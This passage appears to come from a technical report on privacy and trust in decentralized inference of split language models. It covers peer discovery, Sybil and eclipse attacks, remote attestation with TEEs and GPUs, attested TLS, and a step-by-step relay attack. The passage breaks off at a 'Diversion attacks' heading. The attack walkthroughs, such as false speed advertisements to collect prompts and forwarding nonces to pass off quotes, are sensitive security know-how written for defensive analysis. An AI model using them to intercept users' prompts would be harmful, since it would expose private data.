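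llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, does not authenticate peers at all in its remote mode. One computer, the master, controls the calculation and hands parts of it to a program called rpc-server on other machines. According to Arm's *Configure the worker nodes*, these machines receive model parameters, tokens and hidden states (activations) over the connection. llama.cpp itself describes the function as a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept and warns users never to run it on an open network. The project's founder repeated the warning in its security policy, as Gerganov (2025), in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, records.

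CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-34159* rates the severity of a 2026 flaw at 9.8 out of 10. The server skipped a check on incoming data, so anyone who could reach its port could read and change the program's memory and run their own code on the machine, without a password or key. Version b8492 added the missing check, but operators still have to keep strangers away from the port.

By default, rpc-server accepts connections only from its own computer. Arm's guide shows operators how to open it to the network and advises them to admit only trusted IP addresses or traffic from a private network. Such a filter checks where a connection comes from but not which key the other side holds. To use llama.cpp between different owners' machines, the operators would have to run it inside a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that admits only machines with the right keys, and exchange and replace those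 keys themselves.

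## Finding peers when one operator can pose as many

Before a client can authenticate a node, it has to find one that holds the layers it needs. Parallax leaves this to a scheduler. A network without a scheduler can use a distributed hash table (DHT), in which each node stores part of the list of nodes and the layers they hold. Petals uses a DHT based on Kademlia, a 2002 design.

Each record in the table has a label, for example the hash of "Apertus 70B, layer 41", and each node has an ID of the same length. The nodes whose IDs are closest to the label store the record. To calculate a distance, Kademlia compares two numbers bit by bit, writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match, and reads the result as a binary number. With four-bit labels, a lookup could go like this:

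1. The client wants the record with the label 1011. It has two contacts, 0010 (distance 1001, or 9) and 1100 (distance 0111, or 7), and asks the closer one.
2. Node 1100 does not have the record but returns the closest contact on its own list, 1001 (distance 2).
3. Node 1001 returns 1010 (distance 1).
4. Node 1010 has the record and returns the peer IDs of the nodes that hold layer 41.

A node lists many contacts close to itself and few far away, so each step of a lookup usually gets much closer to the label. IPFS, the file-sharing network from which libp2p emerged, uses 256-bit labels and stores each record on the 20 closest nodes. In *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025) measured that a lookup in a network of about 13,000 nodes contacts 22 of them on average before it finds a record.

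### False advertisements

The nodes that store a record do not check whether it is true. In Petals, each server announces which layers it holds and its own measurement of how fast it computes. According to Borzunov and colleagues, the client measures only the network delay, then looks for the chain of servers with the lowest total time. Suppose an honest server has a delay of 50 milliseconds and needs 5 milliseconds for each of its 20 layers, for a total of 150 milliseconds. An attacker with the same delay who claims 1 millisecond per layer appears to need 70 milliseconds. If the attacker also claims to hold all 80 layers, the whole model appears to take 130 milliseconds, compared with 600 for four honest servers.

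If the attacker doesn't have the layers, the request fails and the client bans the node, but by then the client has sent it the activations for the whole prompt. An operator without a GPU can therefore collect prompts and return under a new peer ID after each ban.

An attacker can also announce false speeds to drive honest servers away from certain layers. A new Petals server picks the layers with the lowest total announced speed, and a running server switches layers if that would raise the network's throughput by at least 20%. If an attacker announces very high speeds for layers 41 to 60, honest servers move towards other layers, and the attacker soon has little competition.

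### Eclipse attacks

In an eclipse attack, all the peers that a victim can see belong to one attacker. *Total Eclipse of the Heart* (2020) describes how IPFS version 0.4.23 was open to this attack because it had no countermeasures. In the most effective variant, the attacker's nodes sent the victim unsolicited data. The victim's software rated those nodes as useful contacts and dropped honest ones to make room. Version 0.7 stopped this by keeping long-standing contacts and limiting how many could come from the same part of the internet.

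An attacker can also eclipse a single record by occupying the places closest to its label. A node's ID comes from a hash of its public key, so the attacker must generate many keys to find IDs close enough, but each attempt takes only about a millionth of a second. De Moura Netto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an ordinary desktop computer generated 20 suitable IDs in less than 1.5 hours. Whoever publishes the record then sends it only to the attacker's 20 nodes, which return a "not found" response to anyone who requests it. Older copies on honest nodes expire after 48 hours.

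An attacker only needs to eclipse the records for one group of layers in a split model, because every chain needs every layer. The attack is also more harmful here than on IPFS, where a file's label is its hash. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2023) points out that Sybil nodes there can hide a file but can't pass off a false one. A list of nodes that hold layer 41 can't be checked this way, so the attacker can return a list of their own nodes.

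One defence checks whether suspiciously many nodes are close to a label. De Moura Netto and colleagues got around it by taking only about 14 of the 20 places closest to the label and returning false records, which made the search stop early. About 80% of lookups failed. They then had the publisher send the record to every node within the distance that normally contains 20 nodes, so that extra nodes could not push out the honest ones. This alone raised the success rate to only 28%. All lookups succeeded once the client also searched along three separate paths, which increased the number of nodes contacted from about 22 to 56.

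The idea of separate paths comes from Baumgart and Mies (2008), in *S/Kademlia*. If a share *m* of the nodes is hostile, a path of *i* steps avoids them all with probability (1 − m)^i. With *d* paths that have no node in common, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − (1 − m)^i)^d

If 20% of nodes are hostile and each path takes three steps, the chance that at least one path avoids every hostile node is 51% with one path and 99.7% with eight. In a simulation of 10,000 nodes, 20% of them hostile, 99% of lookups succeeded. A path without hostile nodes shows the client the honest entries but doesn't remove the false ones, so the client still has to choose between them.

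Baumgart and Mies also make it harder to choose a place in the table. A public key is valid only if hashing it twice gives a value that starts with a set number of zero bits. With 20 zero bits, an honest newcomer must try about a million keys, which takes a second or two. An attacker needs a million times as many attempts for each well-placed ID, so a search that took 1.5 hours on a desktop would take about 180 years. But the attacker can split the search across many machines, and the puzzle does little to stop someone who just wants many nodes anywhere in the network.

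### Why identities are hard to tell apart

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks without a central authority. B can learn about other nodes from an authority, from its own tests or from nodes that vouch for others. Without an authority, only tests and vouching remain. A test can show that two identities are separate machines only if it requires something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. Douceur proves four limits:

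- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest admissible node can pass as at least ρ nodes.
- If B tests identities one after another, the attacker can use the same machine for each, so there is no limit.
- If B accepts anyone with *q* vouchers, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can vouch for any number of others.
- If honest nodes run their tests at different times, one weak machine can present a different identity to each group of *q* nodes. With 1,000 honest nodes and *q* = 10, it gets 100 identities accepted.

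To keep identities distinct, all participants would need nearly equal resources, they would all have to test each other at the same time, and each identity would need more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers this unrealistic in a large network.

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 80 times the GPU memory of a gaming PC with 8 GB. Borzunov and colleagues simulated such mixed hardware by splitting three A100 cards into 12 virtual servers, and an attacker could do the same to pose as 12 operators.

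Testing memory doesn't help much either. Douceur's storage test gives each identity different data to store, but every node with layers 41 to 60 holds the same weights, so one copy can serve a hundred identities. Asking all the identities to compute at once is also a weak test, because GPUs process requests much more efficiently in batches than one at a time. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a card that generates 100 tokens per second for a single request and up to 1,600 for a batch. Such a card could pass a simultaneous test as 16 separate nodes. A test large enough to expose it would interrupt users' requests across the network, and an attacker could rent extra GPUs while the test ran.

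Some networks implicitly rely on an authority. One of Douceur's examples is CFS, a storage system that identifies each node partly by a hash of its IP address and so depends on the organisations that allocate addresses. Another is EMBASSY, a platform that ties machines to keys built into their hardware and so depends on the company behind it. Identifying machines by processor ID would likewise make the chip's manufacturer the authority.

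### How exposed a chain is

Suppose an attacker holds a share *f* of the nodes and the client picks *k* of them at random. In a large network, each pick avoids the attacker with probability 1 − f, so all *k* do so with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that at least one node belongs to the attacker is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Attacker's share of nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
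| 1% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 76% | 83% | 97% |

One such node is enough to recover most of a prompt, so a user is better off with a few large nodes than with many small ones. Each replacement node adds one to *k*. If the client picks a new chain of four nodes for each of ten requests, it makes 40 picks, and the chance that the attacker sees at least one request rises to 98.5%. If the client keeps the same four nodes, the chance stays at 34%, but an attacker among them sees all ten requests.

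The share *f* counts identities, not machines or people. An attacker with 10 of 100 nodes who adds 90 more identities holds 100 of 190, or 53%. This raises the exposure of a four-node chain from 34% to 95%, even if the attacker buys no hardware.

The formula also assumes that the client picks at random, whereas real clients prefer fast or cheap nodes. If each of the attacker's nodes is *w* times as likely to be picked as an honest one, the attacker's effective share is

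f′ = wf / (wf + 1 − f)

With *f* = 10% and *w* = 5, the effective share is 36%, and the exposure of a four-node chain is 83%. Exposure is even higher if the client always picks the fastest node. If each of four groups of layers has ten candidates, and the attacker's nodes always claim the highest speed, the client avoids the attacker only when all 40 candidates are honest. Its four-node chain is then as exposed as a chain of 40 nodes picked at random.

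An attacker can also afford to charge the least. Lin and Zhang note that a node may earn extra by reselling prompts, and that income could subsidise a price no honest operator can match. It would be safer for the client to set a minimum speed and a maximum price, then pick at random among the nodes that meet both. Its chains would be slower or more expensive on average, and the attacker would still have their share *f*.

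### What the remedies cost newcomers

Any remedy that makes identities scarce also makes it harder for honest operators to join.

| Remedy | What an honest newcomer needs | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked deposit | Spare money | Lock up more money and withdraw it later |
| Proof of work | Computing time | Use more or faster hardware |
| Vouching | Acquaintances in the network | Win over a few vouchers |
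| Network diversity rules | An address in a range that is not yet full | Rent addresses from many providers |
| Users choose their own peers | Users who already trust the operator | Win the trust of each user |

**Deposits** raise the cost of an attack in proportion to the number of identities it uses. In a network with 1,000 honest nodes and a deposit of $100, an attacker needs 111 nodes for a 10% share and must lock up $11,100. That is a small sum for a company that wants to read other people's prompts, while $100 may deter a student with a gaming card from joining. The network can confiscate a deposit only if it detects an offence, and copying activations leaves no trace. Lin and Zhang propose using a node's unpaid earnings as collateral instead, which reduces the initial deposit to about a ninth of one payment. However, the network then has to check a newcomer's work 16 to 26 times before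 enough earnings build up. Their scheme is meant to deter false results, and it sends strangers only requests that users have allowed outsiders to read.

**Proof of work** costs less but also deters less. At five seconds of computing per identity, one processor core can produce 1,000 identities in 83 minutes. The network can make S/Kademlia's puzzle harder as computers get faster, but this affects owners of old machines most. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a system for joint model training, weighting nodes by their past contributions worked better than a five-second puzzle. New identities start with a reputation of 0.5, while proven honest nodes have more than 0.85. With those weights alone, two newcomers could outweigh one proven node, so the system also limits newcomers' influence during a waiting period. An attacker can still wait out that period, and a curious operator who computes everything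 correctly will earn a high reputation.

**Network diversity rules** limit how many peers may come from the same address range. IPFS nodes accept at most three contacts from any block of 65,536 neighbouring addresses. This doesn't affect most newcomers, but it can shut out a fourth volunteer at the same university. The rule applies to a node's list of contacts, not to the nodes it meets during a lookup, so it doesn't prevent the attack on individual records.

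Vouching and choosing one's own peers can keep out strangers with thousands of identities if the people choosing are careful. But a newcomer without contacts gets no work, however good their hardware. Many researchers still resort to a central authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that about half of the published papers either recommend certification or state the problem without solving it.

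PlanetServe, first called GenTorrent, lets anyone join as a user but keeps a small authority, a committee that signs its node lists. To make the committee harder to infiltrate, Fang and colleagues choose members from different places and rotate them at random. Nodes that run models for the same organisation share one reputation score, so it cannot escape a bad score by adding machines under its own name. A newcomer depends on the committee to register it and rate it fairly.

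PlanetServe also hides who sent a prompt. The user's software encrypts the prompt and cuts it into four pieces, any three of which can restore it. Each piece passes through three other users' computers, called relays, before it reaches the node that runs the model. The node sees the addresses of the last relays but not the user's. In a simulation with 5% malicious nodes, the system scored 0.965 on an anonymity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.954 for onion routing, the method behind the Tor network. A user only has to register an address and a public key, so a Sybil attacker can add many relays.

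The node can still read the prompt, which may contain the user's name. The relays would also slow down a model that is split across nodes. In a chain like A to D, every new token would pass through three relays on the way to A and three on the way back from D. At 25 milliseconds per extra hop, this would add 150 milliseconds to each token.

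## Remote attestation: proving what software and hardware a node runs

Remote attestation lets B check what software C is running. C's processor hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that C's operator cannot read. B needs this because a secure channel does not reveal what C is running, and C's own program could report a false hash. Attestation also needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program's memory from the machine's operator. Otherwise, the operator could change the software after it was hashed or read its memory.

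### What a TEE isolates

On servers, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one, the host, under a control program called the hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read all the virtual machine's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor prevents this by encrypting each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The processor decrypts the memory inside the chip, and the hypervisor never gets the key.

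The virtual machine has to share some memory with the host to exchange data with the outside. *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) distinguishes private pages, which only the virtual machine can read, from shared pages, which the host can also read. Network traffic passes through shared pages, but the host can't read B's activations there if the handshake with B is completed inside the virtual machine. This requires C's private keys to be inside it too. The host can still see how much data passes and when, drop packets, or switch the machine off.

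Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP support remote attestation. They come in server processors, Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC, according to *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024). A home PC with a gaming card has neither, so a network that requires attestation excludes much of the idle hardware it could otherwise use.

### From the challenge to the decision

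The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. When B checks C, C is the attester and B is the relying party. B can also be the verifier. The procedure has six steps:

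1. When C's virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, such as the operating system's kernel, before starting it, and so on. The hashes together form the measurement.
2. B sends C a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. C's program puts the nonce into a field that it can fill freely and requests a quote. The hardware signs the quote with its attestation key (AK):

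   quote = Sign_AK(measurement, firmware version, field)

4. C sends B the quote with a chain of certificates that leads from the attestation key to the chip maker's root key. B already has the root key.
5. B compares the measurement with its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.
6. B sends activations to C or looks for another node.

B should accept the quote only if all of these conditions hold:

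- Every certificate in the chain is valid, and the maker has not revoked any.
- The signature matches the attestation key.
- The field contains B's nonce.
- The measurement is one of B's reference values.
- The firmware version is at least the minimum that B requires.
- Debug mode, which lets the host read the memory, is off.

Without the nonce, C's operator could save a quote from the approved program, install a different program and send the old quote. The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the quote after B sent the challenge, but the measurement may date from a start-up weeks ago.

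The firmware version matters because a processor with outdated firmware still has a genuine key and signs valid quotes. StackWarp, a flaw in AMD's server processors, lets an attacker steal keys and passwords from confidential virtual machines. AMD told SecurityWeek that patches had been available since July 2025. B can recognise an unpatched machine only by its firmware version number.

Even a valid quote may come from a machine other than the one B is connected to, unless the field also ties the quote to the connection.

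If C has many neighbours, a separate verifier can check C's quote once and sign a result, which C shows to each neighbour. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model. In their background-check model, B receives the quote and forwards it to the verifier. Both models save B some work but make B depend on the verifier, which is a reason for B to run the checks itself in a network without a central authority.

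*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) reports that attesting a processor and a GPU at the start of a chat took 2 to 6 seconds, including calls to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services. At that speed, a client that checked four nodes one after another would wait 8 to 24 seconds, so it should check them at the same time or before the user types anything.

### TDX, SEV-SNP and Nitro

Amazon Web Services offers a third system, Nitro, which relies on Amazon's own hypervisor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that Nitro is not a hardware TEE because it does not encrypt memory or isolate it the way Intel's and AMD's processors do.

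| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the host out | The processor | The processor | Amazon's hypervisor |
| What the measurement covers | The initial virtual machine, plus registers for later start-up stages | The initial virtual machine | The program image |
| Whose root key B needs | Intel's | AMD's | Amazon's |
| Who can run a node | Anyone with a suitable Xeon server | Anyone with a suitable EPYC server | Customers of AWS |

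SEV-SNP has no registers for later stages, so the initial software must contain the hashes of whatever it loads next, or a separate component must record them. Nitro is the easiest to check because one chain of signatures leads to Amazon. But it doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with access to the machines, and nobody outside AWS can produce a Nitro quote. All of an enclave's network traffic also has to pass through the virtual machine that started it. The Ritual engineer found that this severely slows demanding workloads.

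A cloud provider can change what a TDX quote covers. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor's initial measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software that runs beneath the customer's operating system. That layer also manages the virtual security chip that provides the customer's own start-up measurements. If C is a rented Azure machine, B can't verify anything about C's program without trusting Microsoft's layer.

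### How a GPU attests

A processor's quote does not cover the GPU, which does most of the calculation. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the H100, a data-centre GPU. This feature requires a confidential virtual machine and places a firewall around the GPU's memory and control registers. When Gu and colleagues tried to read the whole register space from the host, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 fields still returned values, and the team asked NVIDIA why these need to stay readable.

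The GPU's attestation resembles the processor's:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip.
2. At each start, the GPU derives an attestation key from a secret in the chip and the hashes of its firmware. It signs the certificate for this key with the identity key.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any of them has been revoked.
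4. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from it, downloads the matching reference values from another NVIDIA service, and compares them.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's attestation report lets a relying party verify that it is dealing with a genuine NVIDIA Hopper GPU (the H100's generation) in confidential mode. The attestation report does not identify the language model. The virtual machine loads the model's weights and sends the GPU its commands, so identifying the model depends on the processor's measurement.

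B therefore needs both pieces of evidence, and they must come from the same machine. Suppose C's operator owns a confidential server with an ordinary GPU and has access to an H100 elsewhere. The server's processor produces a genuine quote, and the H100 produces a genuine report. If B checks them separately, it accepts both, and C's virtual machine may then send the decrypted activations to the ordinary GPU, whose memory the operator can read. Using the same nonce for both does not prevent this, because the operator can forward the nonce to the H100.

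To close this gap, the software in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and should refuse to work unless the GPU in that session signed the report. It can then put a hash of the GPU's report into the field of the processor's quote. B can rely on this check because the processor has measured the software that performs it. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, puts the GPU's evidence into the node's combined report, and a central service checks it alongside the processor's measurement.

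Attestation can also leave part of a node with several GPUs unverified. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested confidential groups of NVIDIA B300 GPUs that exchange data through shared switches. Software on the host sets up these switches, and the virtual machine cannot yet verify that software or the routes it has programmed.

### How much speed it costs

The slowdown ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mostly on the software and the workload. The newest figures come from Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, and from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai. Both companies have a stake in confidential computing.

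| GPU | Workload | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Model with 3 billion parameters | 22% | Biderman and colleagues |
| H100 | Model with 32 billion parameters | 0.3% | Biderman and colleagues |
| B200 | Adapted software | Under 1% to about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Unmodified software, one GPU | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Light, steady load | 1% | Yin and Wang |
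| B300 | Heavy load, models that use all their parameters for each token | 13–14% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Heavy load, models that use only some of them | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |

The GPU itself hardly slows down. On the B300, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown occurs between the virtual machine and the GPU, where all data and commands travel encrypted. On the B200, each command took 15.7 microseconds to submit instead of 3.45. Programs that normally copy data during a calculation also have to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid avoided most of the slowdown by bundling commands and moving the copying to a separate thread. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one model by switching off a scheduling option.

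Confidential mode also stops network cards from writing directly to GPU memory. That slows transfers in a data centre, but activations from the internet pass through the host computer's memory anyway. On the B200, an encrypted copy of 64 KB to the GPU takes about 35 microseconds. Copying the 16 KiB activation of one Apertus token should take no longer, while sending it over a 100 Mbit/s link takes about a millisecond.

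Loading the weights can take much longer. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with the usual software and 8.4 seconds with a loader adapted to confidential mode. At the same rates, a replacement node would load its 35 GB in more than two and a half minutes with the usual software or about five seconds with the adapted loader.

### Covering the weights

Measuring only the program does not show which weights it uses, so C's operator could run the approved program with weights rounded to 4 bits. To prevent this, the network can include the hash of the correct weights in the configuration that the hardware measures. C's program hashes the weights when it loads them and stops if the result differs. If the operator changes the expected hash, the measurement changes and B rejects the quote.

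The weights are stored on a disk that the host controls, so the operator could swap the file after the program checks it but before the program loads it. To prevent this, the program must either copy the weights into private memory before hashing them and then use that copy, or use a tree of hashes to check each block as it is read from the disk. Meyer describes a system that protects its operating system's files with a hash tree.

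A node might hold any run of consecutive layers. With 80 layers, there are 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible runs, each with its own hash. Putting one hash per layer into the measured configuration is easier and takes 80 × 32 = 2,560 bytes. C's program checks the layers it loads against these hashes and adds the layer numbers to the data that the quote's field covers. B can believe these numbers because the measurement shows which program filled the field.

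### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. For example, if C ran the flawed version of llama.cpp's rpc-server in a TEE, it would still produce a valid quote. An attacker could then take over the program, and C's measurement would stay the same because it records only what C loaded at start-up. The TEE can have bugs too. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack that defeated the protection on all AMD processors that supported SEV-SNP.

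The hash may also leave out something that affects the program. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) found such a gap in the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, including which devices exist and how to switch them on. In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables. Some contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to all of its memory.

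A malicious host can therefore add its own program to the tables. The virtual machine starts with the approved software, so the measurement is correct. The operating system then runs the host's program, which changes the private memory and gives the host full control. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the access comes from inside the virtual machine. The attack worked on Linux and Windows and doesn't depend on the type of processor. Meyer reproduced it on Contrast, a system for running confidential virtual machines, and writes that it applies to most products of this kind.

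One remedy is to measure the tables too, which Intel's TDX firmware does if the provider configures it correctly. But the tables vary with memory size, processor count and devices, so each configuration needs its own reference value. Takekoshi and colleagues also ask who would audit tables that come from an untrusted cloud.

They propose a sandbox that lets these programs reach shared memory but not private memory. It stopped the attack and let normal table programs work on all 18 combinations of cloud provider, operating system and processor they tested. It slowed these programs' memory accesses by 15% on Linux and 76% on Windows, but such accesses are rare and happen mostly at start-up. A proposed patch for Linux, Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), imposes a similar restriction. The sandbox is part of the operating system, so the processor measures it, and B can reject any node that lacks it.

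### Who decides which software is approved

Someone has to supply the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues expect the manufacturer to do this in most cases, which works for firmware but not for a program that volunteers wrote. Biderman and colleagues measured their own software once and published the hash. Their users can check that the server runs this software, but they have to trust the team's description of what it does. The team also notes that its demonstration runs on closed Azure software and so requires trust in Microsoft.

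**Reproducible builds** link the hash to public source code. If everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, B's operator can calculate the reference value without trusting the developers' copy. This requires everyone to use the same tools and settings, and to deal with details such as the date, which compilers often insert and which change the file. Somebody also has to read the source, since a backdoor in it will be in every copy.

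Firmware is often the weak point. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but it builds the firmware with internal tools and does not publish the source, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. If C is a rented Google machine, B can verify that C started with Google's firmware but can't read the source code to check what that firmware does.

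**A public log** of releases makes it harder to target one victim. Without one, developers could give C's operator a special version that copies prompts and quietly tell B to accept its hash. If B accepts only logged releases, that version has to appear publicly. The log does not show whether a release is safe, but it lets others compile the release and compare the hashes.

**An on-chain list** stores the approved hashes in a program on a blockchain. In the design by Lee and colleagues, a verification service on the blockchain checks a node's quote, and the network then records the node's public key. According to the Ritual engineer, checking an Intel quote costs 4 to 5 million units of "gas", which measures computation on Ethereum and similar blockchains. This check costs about 200 times as much as a simple payment, so it is affordable at registration but not for every connection.

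The network also needs rules for changing the list. If one developer holds the key that can add a hash, the network has a central authority. If token holders vote, a majority can approve a version with a backdoor. A week-long waiting period would give others time to inspect each new release, but it would also delay urgent repairs. The network can remove a faulty version without waiting, although this shuts out every node that still runs it.

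B's operator can also keep a private list, which leaves the decision with the person whose node forwards the data. But if A, B, C and D approve different versions, they may not be able to form a chain. Most operators would probably copy the list of someone they trust.

### The chip maker's authority

The chip maker remains an authority no matter who chooses the software. B believes C's quote because Intel or AMD certified the key that signed it. A maker could certify a key that it keeps in a file and use that key to sign any measurement. Biderman and colleagues state that they trust the chip makers and their firmware. Outsiders can check little of that firmware, since Gu and colleagues found that most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing software is closed. NVIDIA also runs the services that list revoked certificates and supply reference values for its firmware, so it can stop vouching for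 a GPU that somebody already owns.

The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the secrets used to derive each processor's keys, and that a government could force the companies to hand them over, but calls this speculative. An operator with physical access to a server may be able to forge attestation quotes without the manufacturer's help, because researchers have done so with keys they extracted from running servers.

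B can store the keys of particular machines instead of the maker's root key, so that it doesn't have to rely on everything the maker certifies. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this, but B must first learn that each key belongs to a sound machine, either from the maker or by having somebody examine the machine. A newcomer's machine would need the same examination, so the network would no longer be permissionless.

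Using hardware from several makers does not reduce the risk that a prompt leaks, because one leaking node is enough to expose it. If nodes A and C have Intel processors, B and D have AMD processors, and all four have NVIDIA GPUs, the user has to trust all three companies.

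## Tying an attestation to the connection that carries the data

A quote shows that an approved program is running on some machine, but not that this program is at the other end of the connection over which a node sends its activations. In *Trust, But Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection for Gaia, a network whose members serve language models from their own computers. They argue that even if a model provably runs inside a TEE, nobody can verify that the server uses it to answer requests, because many parts of an AI server are outside the TEE. An operator could start the approved program, collect its quote and use a different program to handle the traffic.

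The standard reply is to have the program in the TEE create the key for the connection. On the first link of the chain, where A is about to send activations to B, this works as follows:

1. B's program generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
2. It puts a hash of the public key into the quote's free field, and the hardware signs the quote.
3. During the handshake with A, B's program signs with the private key.
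4. A checks the quote, then checks that the hash in it matches the key that signed the handshake.

A different program on B's machine doesn't have the private key, so it can't complete the handshake. Engineers call this combination attested TLS. An early version, Intel's RA-TLS, puts the quote into a self-signed certificate.

The reply holds only if the program in the TEE also decrypts the traffic. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes services in which a gateway outside the TEE decrypts the TLS connection. Such a service needs a second layer of encryption that ends inside the TEE.

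The same gap can exist within a single machine. Intel's older SGX technology protects only part of a program, called an enclave. The unprotected part calls the enclave and handles its inputs and outputs, but the enclave's quote doesn't cover that part. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate program that measures the unprotected part and includes the result in the evidence. Two enclaves on the same machine share a key that other machines can't derive, so an operator can't substitute measurements from another machine. Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving security properties, but they assume that an attacker can't change the Linux kernel after start-up. That is a strong assumption to make about a stranger's computer. A confidential virtual machine avoids the problem by containing the whole program and its operating system.

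### Before, during or after the handshake

B can create its quote at three different times, and the choice determines what the quote can vouch for. A TLS 1.3 handshake between A and B has five steps:

1. A sends a message called ClientHello, with a random number and *g^a*.
2. B answers with ServerHello, which contains another random number and *g^b*. Both sides calculate the shared secret *g^(ab)*. From this secret and the two messages, they derive keys for the rest of the handshake.
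3. B sends its certificate, a signature over the exchange so far, and a closing message called Finished.
4. Both sides derive the application keys, which will encrypt the actual data, from the shared secret and all messages up to B's Finished.
5. A sends its own Finished message, followed by the activations.

Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, compares the three options.

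| When B creates the quote | What the quote can be tied to | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | B's public key | B can reuse the quote, and TLS stays as it is | The quote may be out of date |
| During step 3 | A's nonce, B's public key and at most the handshake keys | A knows the result when the handshake ends | The handshake takes longer, and a later check needs a new connection |
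| After the handshake | The application keys | B can attest again on the same connection, and TLS stays as it is | The first check takes an extra round trip, and A has to hold back its data |

A quote sent in step 3 cannot depend on the application keys, because those keys depend on the message that contains the quote.

After the handshake, TLS lets both sides derive an extra value from the session's secrets, called exported keying material. It is different for every session, and outsiders can't calculate it. B includes it in the quote:

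quote = Sign_AK(measurement, firmware version, H(nonce, exported value))

A calculates the exported value at its own end and compares it with the one in B's quote. If somebody sits between A and B, there are two sessions with different values, so B's quote doesn't match A's session.

### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, an impostor passes off another machine's genuine quote as their own. Suppose the impostor, M, has no TEE, and B is a genuine node whose quote contains only a nonce:

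1. A connects to M, either because M has redirected a connection meant for B or because M has advertised the layers that A is looking for.
2. A sends M a fresh nonce.
3. M opens a separate connection to B and sends B the same nonce.
4. B's hardware signs a quote with the approved measurement and the nonce, and B sends it to M.
5. M passes the quote to A.
6. A finds a valid signature, an approved measurement and its own nonce, so it sends M the activations.

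M can copy the activations and let B do the calculation, so the user still gets a correct answer. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) shows that M only has to forward the nonce and needs no stolen key.

Checking the peer ID stops M only if A wants to reach B in particular. If A accepts any node with a valid quote, M can use their own peer ID. An operator with one confidential server could then pass off a hundred gaming PCs as protected nodes.

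Adding a hash of B's public key to the quote stops this version, because M can't sign the handshake with B's private key. But if that key has leaked, M can still impersonate B:

1. A sends M a nonce and *g^a*.
2. M connects to B, forwards the nonce and receives a quote that contains it, along with the hash of B's public key.
3. M picks a secret *m* and sends A *g^m*, B's certificate and B's quote, then signs the exchange with B's stolen key.
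4. A finds that the hash in the quote matches the key that signed the handshake.
5. A encrypts the activations with keys derived from *g^(am)*, which M can also calculate.

A private key can leak from a TEE through physical access, side channels (clues such as timing) or transient execution, in which an attacker exploits instructions that the processor runs speculatively (National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*). The key may also have existed outside the TEE, for instance if the operator supplied it when the program started. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) also lists poor random numbers as a cause. Some AMD processors could return numbers that were not random enough and still report success, so a program might generate a key that others can guess.

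Anyone who can extract a key from B's protected memory can probably read the activations there too. But once M has the key, M no longer needs access to B's hardware. Until B replaces the key, M only has to reach B over the network to get a fresh quote for each victim.

### Diversion attacks

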